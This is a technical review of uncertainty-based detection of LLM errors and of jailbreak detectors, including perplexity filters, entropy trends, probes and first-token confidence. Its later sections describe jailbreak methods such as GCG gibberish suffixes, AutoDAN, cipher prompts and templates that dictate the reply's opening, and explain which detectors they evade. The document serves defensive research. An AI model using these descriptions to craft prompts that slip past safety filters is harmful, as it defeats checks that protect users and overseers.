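Uncertainty scores based on a model's own probabilities can detect errors when the model's answers vary between samples. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the scores are as low as they would be for a right one. Scores can also be high when the model has made no error, because many questions have several good answers. Drawing more samples doesn't fix either problem.

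### Errors that the model repeats

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the model answered hydrogen, but the right answer is hydrogen chloride. The model gave its answer a probability of 0.98, and ten further sampled answers all meant the same thing, so the semantic entropy was zero.

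Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.98 on two questions, and is right on one and wrong on the other. A score computed only from these probabilities must be the same for both. Perplexity, TokenSAR and semantic entropy process the model's output in different ways, but none of them adds evidence about hydrochloric acid.

Low entropy usually accompanies right answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove how far one can rely on this when a question has a single right answer. They measure the model's error as −log p(y*), where p(y*) is the probability it gives to the right answer. High entropy guarantees some error. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.50 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least 0.22.

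For low entropy there is only a guarantee about averages:

P(right | H ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L̄ / [−log(1 − γ) × P(H ≤ δ)]

Here δ is the entropy threshold, L̄ is the model's average error over all questions, and γ is the lowest probability the top answer can have when the entropy is below the threshold. A threshold of 0.33 nats makes γ about 0.9. If 80% of questions fall below it and the average error is 0.3 nats, at least 84% of the low-entropy answers are right. On harder questions with an average error of 1 nat, the guaranteed minimum drops to 46%. Users can't tell from entropy alone which case applies, because calculating L̄ requires the right answers.

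*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty quantification methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. That is a fair description of the calculation, but consistency still helps predict correctness when a model is usually right, which is how semantic entropy can reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia.

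### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model might repeat a falsehood because it never learned the correct answer. To rule this out, Simhi and colleagues first looked for questions that each model could answer. They asked every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the model as able to answer it only if all six replies matched the reference answer exactly.

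They then asked the same questions after different introductions. One, in a child's voice, asked for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needed to pass. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

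Some answers that had been right six times out of six were now wrong. The researchers counted an error as confident if its confidence score was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure of confidence.

The two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With confidence measured by token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict, though less often than the confident ones.

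Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made confidence less informative. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Size didn't help either, since Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

Simhi and colleagues also tested three rules for withholding doubtful answers, based on token probability, predictive entropy and the number of different answers in a sample. All three missed a substantial share of the errors, and counting different answers did worst. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also withhold more correct answers, many of which have low confidence.

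The true rate of confident errors may be somewhat lower than these results suggest, because some of the "errors" look correct. In one of the six examples Simhi and colleagues print, the model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. It answered "species richness", which is arguably a better term than the reference answer, "biodiversity". In another, the model was asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. It answered Molly Parker, who had the role in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. Correct answers mislabelled as errors are likely to be concentrated among the confident errors, since models tend to be more confident when they are right.

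A follow-up, *HACK*, by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorts hallucinations by whether the model can give the right answer and whether it is confident in the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model cannot | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To check that the rows reflect a real difference, the researchers tried to correct the errors by steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for right and wrong answers, and added it while the model answered. Steering can only help if the model already holds the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models could answer, and 5% to 7% on questions they could not.

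The follow-up also used more ordinary prompts. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly, and 9% to 43% of the errors under realistic prompts were confident. If a model gets 10% of such questions wrong and a quarter of those errors are confident, a system that relies on confidence to catch errors will miss two or three per hundred such questions.

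### Errors that build on earlier errors

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a false claim in a long answer may lead it to write more falsehoods that fit the first. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (July 2026) measured this effect in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. The models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each one.

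In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of Qwen3-8B's claims that came right after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that came right after a supported claim. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%. This does not prove that one error causes the next, because errors may cluster in the harder part of an answer.

A further experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. Chakrabarti ran a larger model beside the one being tested and used it to reduce the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. These figures are an upper limit because they come from the best setting found for each model. A developer who can run the larger model could also let it write the answer instead.

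The study's title refers to how quickly answers get worse, and larger models are still more accurate overall. On one set of prompts, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and about 28% at the end, compared with about 63% and 72% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Entropy is a poor guide to these later errors because it falls back so quickly. In four Qwen3 models, token entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim but lost half of that rise within a single token. Disagreement with a larger model took about three to five tokens to fall by half, so the text was fluent and predictable again while the models' predictions still differed.

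Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy detects follow-on errors, using 25 separate answers to each prompt. For every unsupported claim, an inference model judged whether each of the 25 answers supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy of those three shares. If 20 answers did neither, four supported the claim and one contradicted it, the entropy would be 0.60 nats. The averages below compare the first error in a run with the errors that came directly after it:

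| Model | Entropy, first errors | Entropy, follow-on errors | First errors | Follow-on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on first errors, and follow-on errors were almost four times as common. A threshold tuned on first errors would therefore miss many follow-on errors. The study overstates this result when it calls semantic entropy "blind" to follow-on errors. It reports no AUROC and no entropy for supported claims, so follow-on errors may still score higher than true statements.

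The design may also explain part of the drop. The 25 answers were fresh replies to the original prompt, so they did not contain the earlier error. An obscure claim late in one answer may appear in none of the others. All 25 then count as "neither" and the entropy is zero, even though the lack of support is a reason to suspect the claim. A score that counted how many answers support the claim would flag it.

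### Questions with several good answers

The opposite failure is a high uncertainty score for a good answer. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks one hormone, insulin, so an accurate model should always give the same answer. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, including metformin and the sulfonylureas, so an accurate model may name different ones on different runs.

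To describe such questions, they replace the single right answer with a distribution p* over good answers, and split the total uncertainty in two:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy between p* and the model's distribution p. H(p*) measures the variety among good answers, and the KL divergence measures the model's error, which is zero when p matches p*. With a single right answer, H(p*) is zero and the KL divergence reduces to −log p(y*), the measure of error in the guarantee above.

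Tomov and colleagues prove that when several answers may be good, no function of the model's distribution p over K answers can recover its error. If the true distribution p* equals p, the error is zero. If the only good answer is the one the model considers least likely, its probability under p is at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. A score based only on p is the same in both cases. Training several versions of the model does not solve the problem. If each version is certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if all the answers are equally good.

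The researchers tested this on two question sets, estimating p* from how often facts appear together in text. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the estimated shares are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. Existing uncertainty methods did little better than chance on these sets.

That result concerns a strict target. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two components 0.01 each has an error of about 1.9 nats by this measure, even though "heat" is always a correct reply and would satisfy a user who needs only one component.

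Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, count any good answer as correct, which is closer to what such a user wants. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions with help from GPT-5, and human annotators checked them. The first version has a single correct answer. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits a detail needed to answer it, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

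They tested 16 methods on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, compares the accuracy gained by rejecting the most uncertain answers first with the gain from a perfect ordering. A perfect score gets 1 and random rejection gets 0. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several good answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
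|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse when questions had several right answers, but they stayed well above random. Entropy is therefore a weaker sign of error on such questions, but still useful. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was the best method when there was one right answer but fell behind semantic entropy when there were several.

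Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several good answers and too low when it is ambiguous. When there are several good answers, the model divides its probability among them. If four are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 and a negative log-probability of 1.39 nats, even though any of them would be right. On ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one reading and answered it consistently, with lower uncertainty than on ordinary wrong answers. A single threshold cannot correct for both problems, because raising it to accept more good answers also accepts more answers to ambiguous questions.

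### How labels and length can flatter a detector

All these experiments require judging which answers are wrong. The rule for doing so is often unstated, a practice that Liang and colleagues criticise, citing 2025 papers by Janiak and colleagues and by Santilli and colleagues. The rule matters most when its mistakes correlate with the score being tested, which can easily happen if both depend on answer length.

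Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are right. Length is unrelated to error here, so a score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose researchers then label the answers by how closely their wording matches a short reference, and this rule wrongly rejects half of the right long answers. Now 30 long answers and 10 short ones are labelled wrong, and the length score's AUROC rises to 0.71. Sequence log-probability also penalises long answers, so its AUROC would be inflated in the same way, and a paper could report that it detects errors when it does not.

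Labelling mistakes can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a model confidently and correctly names Molly Parker but the reference lists only June Lockhart, a sound score appears to have missed an error. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 randomly chosen errors by hand and found that their exact-match rule had wrongly rejected only one. This is reassuring, but a sample of 40 can't exclude a rate above 10%, and comparing answers with the reference would not reveal correct answers that the reference omits.

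Researchers can control for length fairly easily. Goloburda and colleagues checked that answers had similar lengths across their three kinds of question, so length is unlikely to explain the differences between them. For any detector, researchers can also rank the same answers by length alone and compare the resulting AUROC with the detector's.

### Arbitrary and systematic errors

Defenders of semantic entropy can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that the method was proposed for arbitrary errors, so missing errors that a model repeats is a limit of its scope and not a defect. Its developers never claimed that a low score proves an answer true.

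The reply is correct about the method's purpose, but the line between arbitrary and systematic errors is less clear than it suggests. Llama named the right gas six times out of six under one prompt and the wrong gas every time under another. Its error was systematic across samples but arbitrary across prompts. Repeated sampling holds the prompt fixed, so it cannot reveal this instability, but rewording the question might. Rewording would not catch every error, since many confident ones appeared under both introductions that Simhi and colleagues used. Developers also cannot know in advance which kind of error an answer contains.

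Another check is to compare a model's answers with those of a second model. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors of different models on questions that both could answer and found an overlap of only 9% to 16%. Two models will therefore often disagree where one is consistently wrong, though the comparison was not limited to confident errors.

Hidden states may also contain information that the sampled answers lack. The same study compared certainty-based rules with probes and found that both detected hallucinations well in general, but on confident errors the rules did much worse and the probes only slightly worse. Adding confident errors to the probes' training data, until they made up 65% of the examples, improved on existing methods by a further 1% to 5%.

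This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers used certainty scores to select the confident errors, and rules based on similar scores were bound to do badly on them. Even so, the probes could distinguish some confident errors from right answers using hidden states. They were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. A semantic entropy probe would probably miss many repeated errors, because it is trained to predict a score that is already low for them. Probes also need access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a commercial API can only reword the question, ask another model or check the answer against a document.

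## Detecting jailbreaks from the prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. The detectors in this section use only the prompt, so a system can block a detected jailbreak after a single pass over the text, before the model replies. They rely on the same quantities as hallucination detectors, but here the model's uncertainty has to track the user's intent, and it is not obvious why it should.

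### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers used optimisation programs to search for strings of tokens that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings were gibberish, so they had high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. A perplexity filter can catch them by running a model over each prompt and blocking those with perplexity above a threshold.

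Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions. The whole-prompt filter accepts a prompt X if its average negative log-probability is below a threshold T:

−(1/|X|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x_<i) < T

The windowed filter applies the same test to stretches of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any stretch fails. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats each and ten garbled ones that average 10. The whole prompt averages 3.7 nats, a perplexity of about 40, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. A window covering only the garbled tokens has a perplexity of about 22,000.

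Jain and colleagues set the thresholds at the highest values they found in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in plain English. Plain harmful requests therefore pass the filter by design, and whether the model refuses them depends on its safety training. The filter detects garbled text, which one type of attack happened to contain in 2023.

In tests on five models of about seven billion parameters, the windowed filter caught every attack that used a 20-token machine-made string, and the whole-prompt filter's only misses were 1% of the attacks on one model. Both filters also flagged normal instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of them on average and the windowed filter 9%, though the windowed filter flagged 16% with one model, Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered losing about one in ten ordinary prompts untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another check instead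 of discarding them.

Some harmless text naturally has high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's work on malicious instructions hidden in documents, lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely false alarms. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, so a single threshold is stricter on short prompts than on long ones. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* attributes the observation about short texts to earlier work by Alon and Kamfonas.

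Perplexity filters also miss jailbreaks written in fluent language. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, one such filter flagged none of 3,000 records.

### Measuring whether entropy rises or falls

Token entropy, unlike perplexity, doesn't depend on which token the user typed next. It measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so it can vary even in a prompt that reads smoothly. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes a detector that takes a baseline entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user message. The detector raises an alarm when the entropy over the user's tokens departs persistently from that baseline.

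Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, published in June, look inside the model instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model once over the prompt and save every token's hidden state at eight evenly spaced layers.
2. Turn each hidden state into a next-token distribution with the logit lens.
3. Compute the entropy of each distribution. A prompt of T tokens gives T − 1 entropies per layer.
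4. Measure whether those entropies tend to rise or fall along the prompt.

Normally a model converts only its last hidden state into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer ℓ:

p^(ℓ) = softmax(W_U h_t^(ℓ))

Here h_t^(ℓ) is the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ, and W_U is the matrix that turns a hidden state into one raw score per vocabulary token. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The approximation is rough because the model learned W_U for last-layer states, and Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can distort earlier ones.

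Their printed formula also omits the model's final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before the conversion in the standard logit lens, as *TriLens* (2026) describes it. If the code omits this step too, the entropy partly reflects the length of the hidden-state vector. Doubling the vector doubles every raw score, which sharpens the distribution and lowers its entropy without changing the order of the tokens.

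Two trend measures produce the main results. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts:

mono = (1 / (T − 2)) Σ 1[d × (H_{t+1} − H_t) > 0]

The bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The direction d is −1 if harmful prompts tend to make entropy fall in that model and +1 if they tend to make it rise. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions t < t′, including pairs far apart:

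τ = (2 / ((T − 1)(T − 2))) Σ sgn(H_t′ − H_t)

τ runs from −1, when entropy falls at every step, to +1, when it rises at every step. It can differ from monotonicity, which can be high even when entropy does not decline overall. For example, a model whose typical direction is downward might produce the entropies 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4. Four of the five steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.8. But entropy is higher at the later position in nine of the 15 pairs and at the earlier position in six, so τ is +0.2, a slight rise.

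### Results by model and layer

Nikolenko and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and harmless ones from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. They paired each harmful set with each harmless set, making six pairs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, averaged over the six pairs. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through each model.

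| Score and layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, middle | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity, last | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.567 |
| Kendall's τ, middle | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's τ, last | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Average entropy, middle | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy, last | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

At the middle layer, monotonicity separates the two classes well on Llama and Qwen but less well on Gemma. Kendall's τ separates them less well but more consistently across models. Average entropy at that layer is a weak signal on Llama and Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is how entropy changes along the prompt, not its level, and that this signal is concentrated in the intermediate layers and degrades at the last layer.

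The last row complicates both conclusions because average entropy at the last layer comes close to the best trend score on Llama and Qwen. The last layer produces the model's ordinary next-token distribution, so a developer could calculate this average from token probabilities, without hidden states or a logit lens. The average entropy figures come from the appendix. Its values are slightly higher than those in the main text where both exist, but the difference in Kendall's τ on Llama and Qwen is less than 0.01.

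Depth also matters less than the title suggests. Monotonicity on Llama is already 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and on Qwen it falls by only 0.012 between the middle and last layers. The drop is large only on Gemma.

Entropy tends to fall over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma. If harmful intent had a general effect on a model's uncertainty, one would expect the effect to have the same sign in all three. Nikolenko and colleagues call the method training-free. It leaves the model unchanged, but it needs labelled prompts to find the direction of the change for each model. With the wrong direction, Gemma's AUROC of 0.796 for Kendall's τ would become 0.204. The researchers note that further fine-tuning could also change the direction.

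### When harmless prompts resemble harmful ones

JailbreakBench, a standard test set for jailbreak research, provides a harder comparison. Its harmless prompts, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste or how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa, cover the same themes as its harmful ones. When Nikolenko and colleagues used these as the harmless class, the mean AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

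They interpret the collapse as a diagnostic rather than a failure. They think the score responds to how a prompt is constructed rather than whether its meaning is harmful, so harmless prompts with the same structure and sensitive wording as harmful ones get similar scores. Because most prompts to an ordinary assistant are routine, they do not expect the same increase in false alarms in normal use. They describe the score as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts and recommend combining it with other signals.

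Overlap between the classes explains only part of this, because two classes with identical score distributions would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.348 means that when a harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, the harmless prompt gets the higher harmfulness score about 65% of the time. Against StrongREJECT, the AUROC on Llama was 0.090, so harmless questions scored as more harmful than harmful ones in about 91% of pairs.

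The score may reflect which dataset a prompt comes from rather than whether the prompt is harmful. The Llama results fit a single ranking of datasets, with AdvBench and the harmless JailbreakBench prompts near the top, followed by HarmBench, StrongREJECT, UltraChat and WildJailbreak. In the original six pairs, every harmful set happened to rank above every harmless one. Adding the harmless JailbreakBench prompts was enough to reverse the result.

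Prompt length could well explain such a ranking. The appendix gives a second definition of monotonicity, the share of entropy's total movement that is upward, and reports a value of 0.297 for one 11-word prompt. A simple count of steps would need at least 37 steps to give 0.297, so the reported scores probably follow this second definition, under which prompt length directly affects the score. Suppose entropy moves by an average of one nat per step and ends four nats below where it began. Over ten steps, it falls by seven nats and rises by three, so 30% of the movement is upward. Over 100 steps, it falls by 52 and rises by 48, so the share is 48%. The score therefore suggests a clear decline for the short prompt and hardly any for the long one, although entropy starts and ends at the same levels in both.

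The four harmless JailbreakBench prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues print are 8 to 11 words long, and each has a Kendall's τ between −0.64 and −0.69. That fits the length explanation but does not establish it. The study leaves comparisons with length and perplexity baselines to future work. Length is not always informative. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) got an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.62 from length alone on their own prompts in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. But Nikolenko and colleagues paired sets from different sources, where lengths can differ far more.

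Detectors may also be picking up on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts from hidden states, using several of the same harmful datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets but often failed on new ones. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, so wording alone was enough to separate most of the prompts.

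Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe on Llama correctly classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless questions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had learned how malicious prompts in these datasets are phrased. The entropy trend is not a trained probe and may not have the same weakness, but the result shows that a high AUROC on such pairs of datasets is weak evidence that a method detects harm.

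The sceptical reading fits the numbers better, mainly because it explains AUROCs well below 0.5. It also matters in practice, because a safety filter should take particular care not to block people with legitimate questions about medical waste or an expired visa. A model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts and only 10% of its harmless ones. Nikolenko and colleagues used the base version of that model, which lacks the Instruct version's safety training.

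### Harmful prompts and successful attacks

Another problem is that Nikolenko and colleagues used the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which have no refusal training for a jailbreak to overcome. Their harmful prompts are also mostly direct requests, without the added framing that makes a prompt a jailbreak. They state that they did not check whether any prompt drew a harmful reply. Their labels therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the results don't show whether the score would detect the jailbreaks that work.

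Luo and colleagues showed in August 2026 that those two targets can differ widely. They trained a score on harmful and safe prompts using the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. They then took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, tested each with and without a jailbreak template, and generated replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the template, the score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 5% to 27%.

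Among the 100 harmful requests with a template, the danger score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.220, meaning that a failed attack scored higher than a successful one in 78% of pairs. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. It still reduced harm slightly and did better than blocking prompts at random.

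Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same attention features to predict whether attacks succeeded, and its AUROC was 0.930, so the model's internal signals did contain that information. Their score measured attention, not entropy, so an entropy trend might behave differently. But a detector with a good AUROC on harmful prompts can still rank successful attacks last, so a developer who wants to stop those attacks needs to test how well the detector identifies them.

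### Probes trained on safety-weighted semantic entropy

A prompt detector can take the model's behaviour into account by using a probe that learns from sampled replies. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapt the semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues built for hallucinations. During training, they group a model's sampled replies to each prompt and compute an entropy score that takes safety into account. A small neural network then learns to predict jailbreak likelihood from the prompt's hidden states at several layers. In use, the detector needs one pass over the prompt and makes its prediction before the model writes a token.

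Ordinary semantic entropy would be a poor training target here. A model that refuses in all ten samples has zero entropy, and so does one that complies in all ten, but only the second is dangerous. Adding a safety judgement can separate the two cases, but the score then no longer measures only uncertainty. The probe may succeed mostly because it predicts whether the replies will be safe.

Yigit and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 58% for labelling every prompt harmful. They used about a hundredth of the computation of defences that sample several replies. Wang and colleagues' probes were similarly accurate at first but became less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, so a developer should test Yigit and colleagues' probes on prompts from new sources,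 including harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Like the entropy trend, the probes need access to hidden states.

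## Detecting jailbreaks from the model's response

A detector can also use the start of the model's reply. A jailbreak brings safety training, which favours a refusal, into conflict with training to follow instructions, which favours an answer. If the model splits its probability between the two, perhaps between "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure", its first word will be more uncertain than after an ordinary prompt. The model already computes these probabilities, so checking them takes very little extra computation.

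This explanation fits some jailbreaks better than others. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a distinction from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Some attacks create competing objectives, for example by ordering the model to play a character with no rules. Others put the request in a form the model can read but its safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher. With a cipher there may be no conflict. Chen and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may also lower confidence because they look unlike the training data. If so, odd but harmless prompts should lower it too.

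### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues call their method Free Jailbreak Detection. It has four steps:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt.
2. Run the model and take its logits for the first token of the reply.
3. Divide the logits by a temperature τ, apply softmax and take the largest probability.
4. Flag the prompt if that probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the reply continue.

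The instruction should widen the gap between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found that it influences the first token more when the prompt is harmless, and they think a jailbreak's text draws the model's attention away from the instruction.

The temperature is there because some models, including Llama 2, give their first token a probability close to 1 whatever the prompt. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and how far the top probability falls depends on the tokens below it. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens:

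| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For the first row, the confidence at temperature 1 is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁹ + e¹), or 0.73. At temperature 2, the logits become 5, 4.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 0.62. The second row has higher confidence than the first at temperature 1 but lower confidence at temperature 2, because its top token has two close competitors that both gain probability as the distribution flattens. Temperature can therefore change how two prompts rank by confidence, which can change the AUROC.

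Chen and colleagues argue that for jailbreaks, the probability outside the top choice tends to be spread more evenly, so a temperature above 1 should expose them. Their tuning supports this only in part. The best temperature for the full method was above 1 on four of the six models, but 0.79 on Guanaco-13B and 0.35 on Vicuna-13B. The differences in confidence can also be tiny. In an example from Llama2-7B, a harmless prompt and a jailbreak both had a confidence of about 0.99998, with the jailbreak slightly higher. A temperature of 1.25 put the harmless prompt higher by about 0.000015.

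The researchers tested the method on chat models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves fluent jailbreak text, Cipher asks the model to converse in code, GCG adds a machine-made string of gibberish, and AdvPrompter uses a second language model to write readable additions to the request. The table gives a selection of the AUROC values:

| Attack and model | First-token confidence | Full method | Perplexity of the prompt |
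|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama2-7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.817 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.745 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.789 |
| Cipher, Llama2-7B | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| Cipher, Vicuna-7B | 0.797 | 0.863 | 0.027 |
| GCG, Llama2-7B | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| GCG, Vicuna-7B | 0.030 | 0.725 | 0.986 |
| AdvPrompter, Vicuna-13B | 0.902 | 0.722 | 0.593 |

First-token confidence alone works well on Llama2-7B. On Vicuna-7B, the AutoDAN jailbreak produced the more confident first token in about 83% of pairs (AUROC 0.171), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is likely because a jailbreak prompt can specify how the reply should start, as an AutoDAN prompt in the study does, and a model that obeys is confident in its first token. Flagging high confidence instead would not solve the problem, because the same model is less confident than usual on Cipher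 prompts.

The full method raises the AUROC for Vicuna-7B on AutoDAN to 0.796, and almost all of the gain comes from the added instruction. The first-token column includes a tuned temperature. Without it, the AutoDAN figures would be 0.874 on Llama2-7B and 0.162 on Vicuna-7B. With the instruction and no temperature scaling, they are 0.944 and 0.786. The instruction doesn't have to mention safety. On Llama2-7B, "Let's think step by step" gave an AUROC of 0.961 against AutoDAN, and a request to promote safety gave 0.962.

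The instruction can also do harm, as the last row of the table shows. And on gibberish strings, an ordinary perplexity filter is still the better detector for Vicuna and Guanaco. (Perplexity fails completely on Cipher because those prompts share a fixed format that is more predictable than ordinary text.)

Chen and colleagues got higher scores by replacing the instruction's words with vectors and training these until harmless prompts gave confident first tokens and jailbreaks gave uncertain ones. On Vicuna-7B this raised the AUROC to 0.997 on AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and to 0.931 on Cipher, which was not. This makes the method closer to a trained classifier, and it needs labelled jailbreaks.

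The method adds very little running time. Replies to the harmless test prompts took 394 seconds without it and 396 with it, compared with 1,568 for SmoothLLM, a defence that runs ten altered copies of each prompt. But users get the reply to the prompt with the instruction added, which may differ from the reply to their original prompt. The harmless prompts came from general collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language tests, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms on sensitive but legitimate questions.

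### Scoring the first ten tokens

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl et al., 2026) presents SENTRY, a detector that examines slightly more of the reply. The model generates ten tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and SENTRY searches them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", which mean that the attack failed. SENTRY then computes TokenSAR, the weighted score from hallucination detection, and sets each token's weight by how far deleting it moves the sentence's average word vector. It flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

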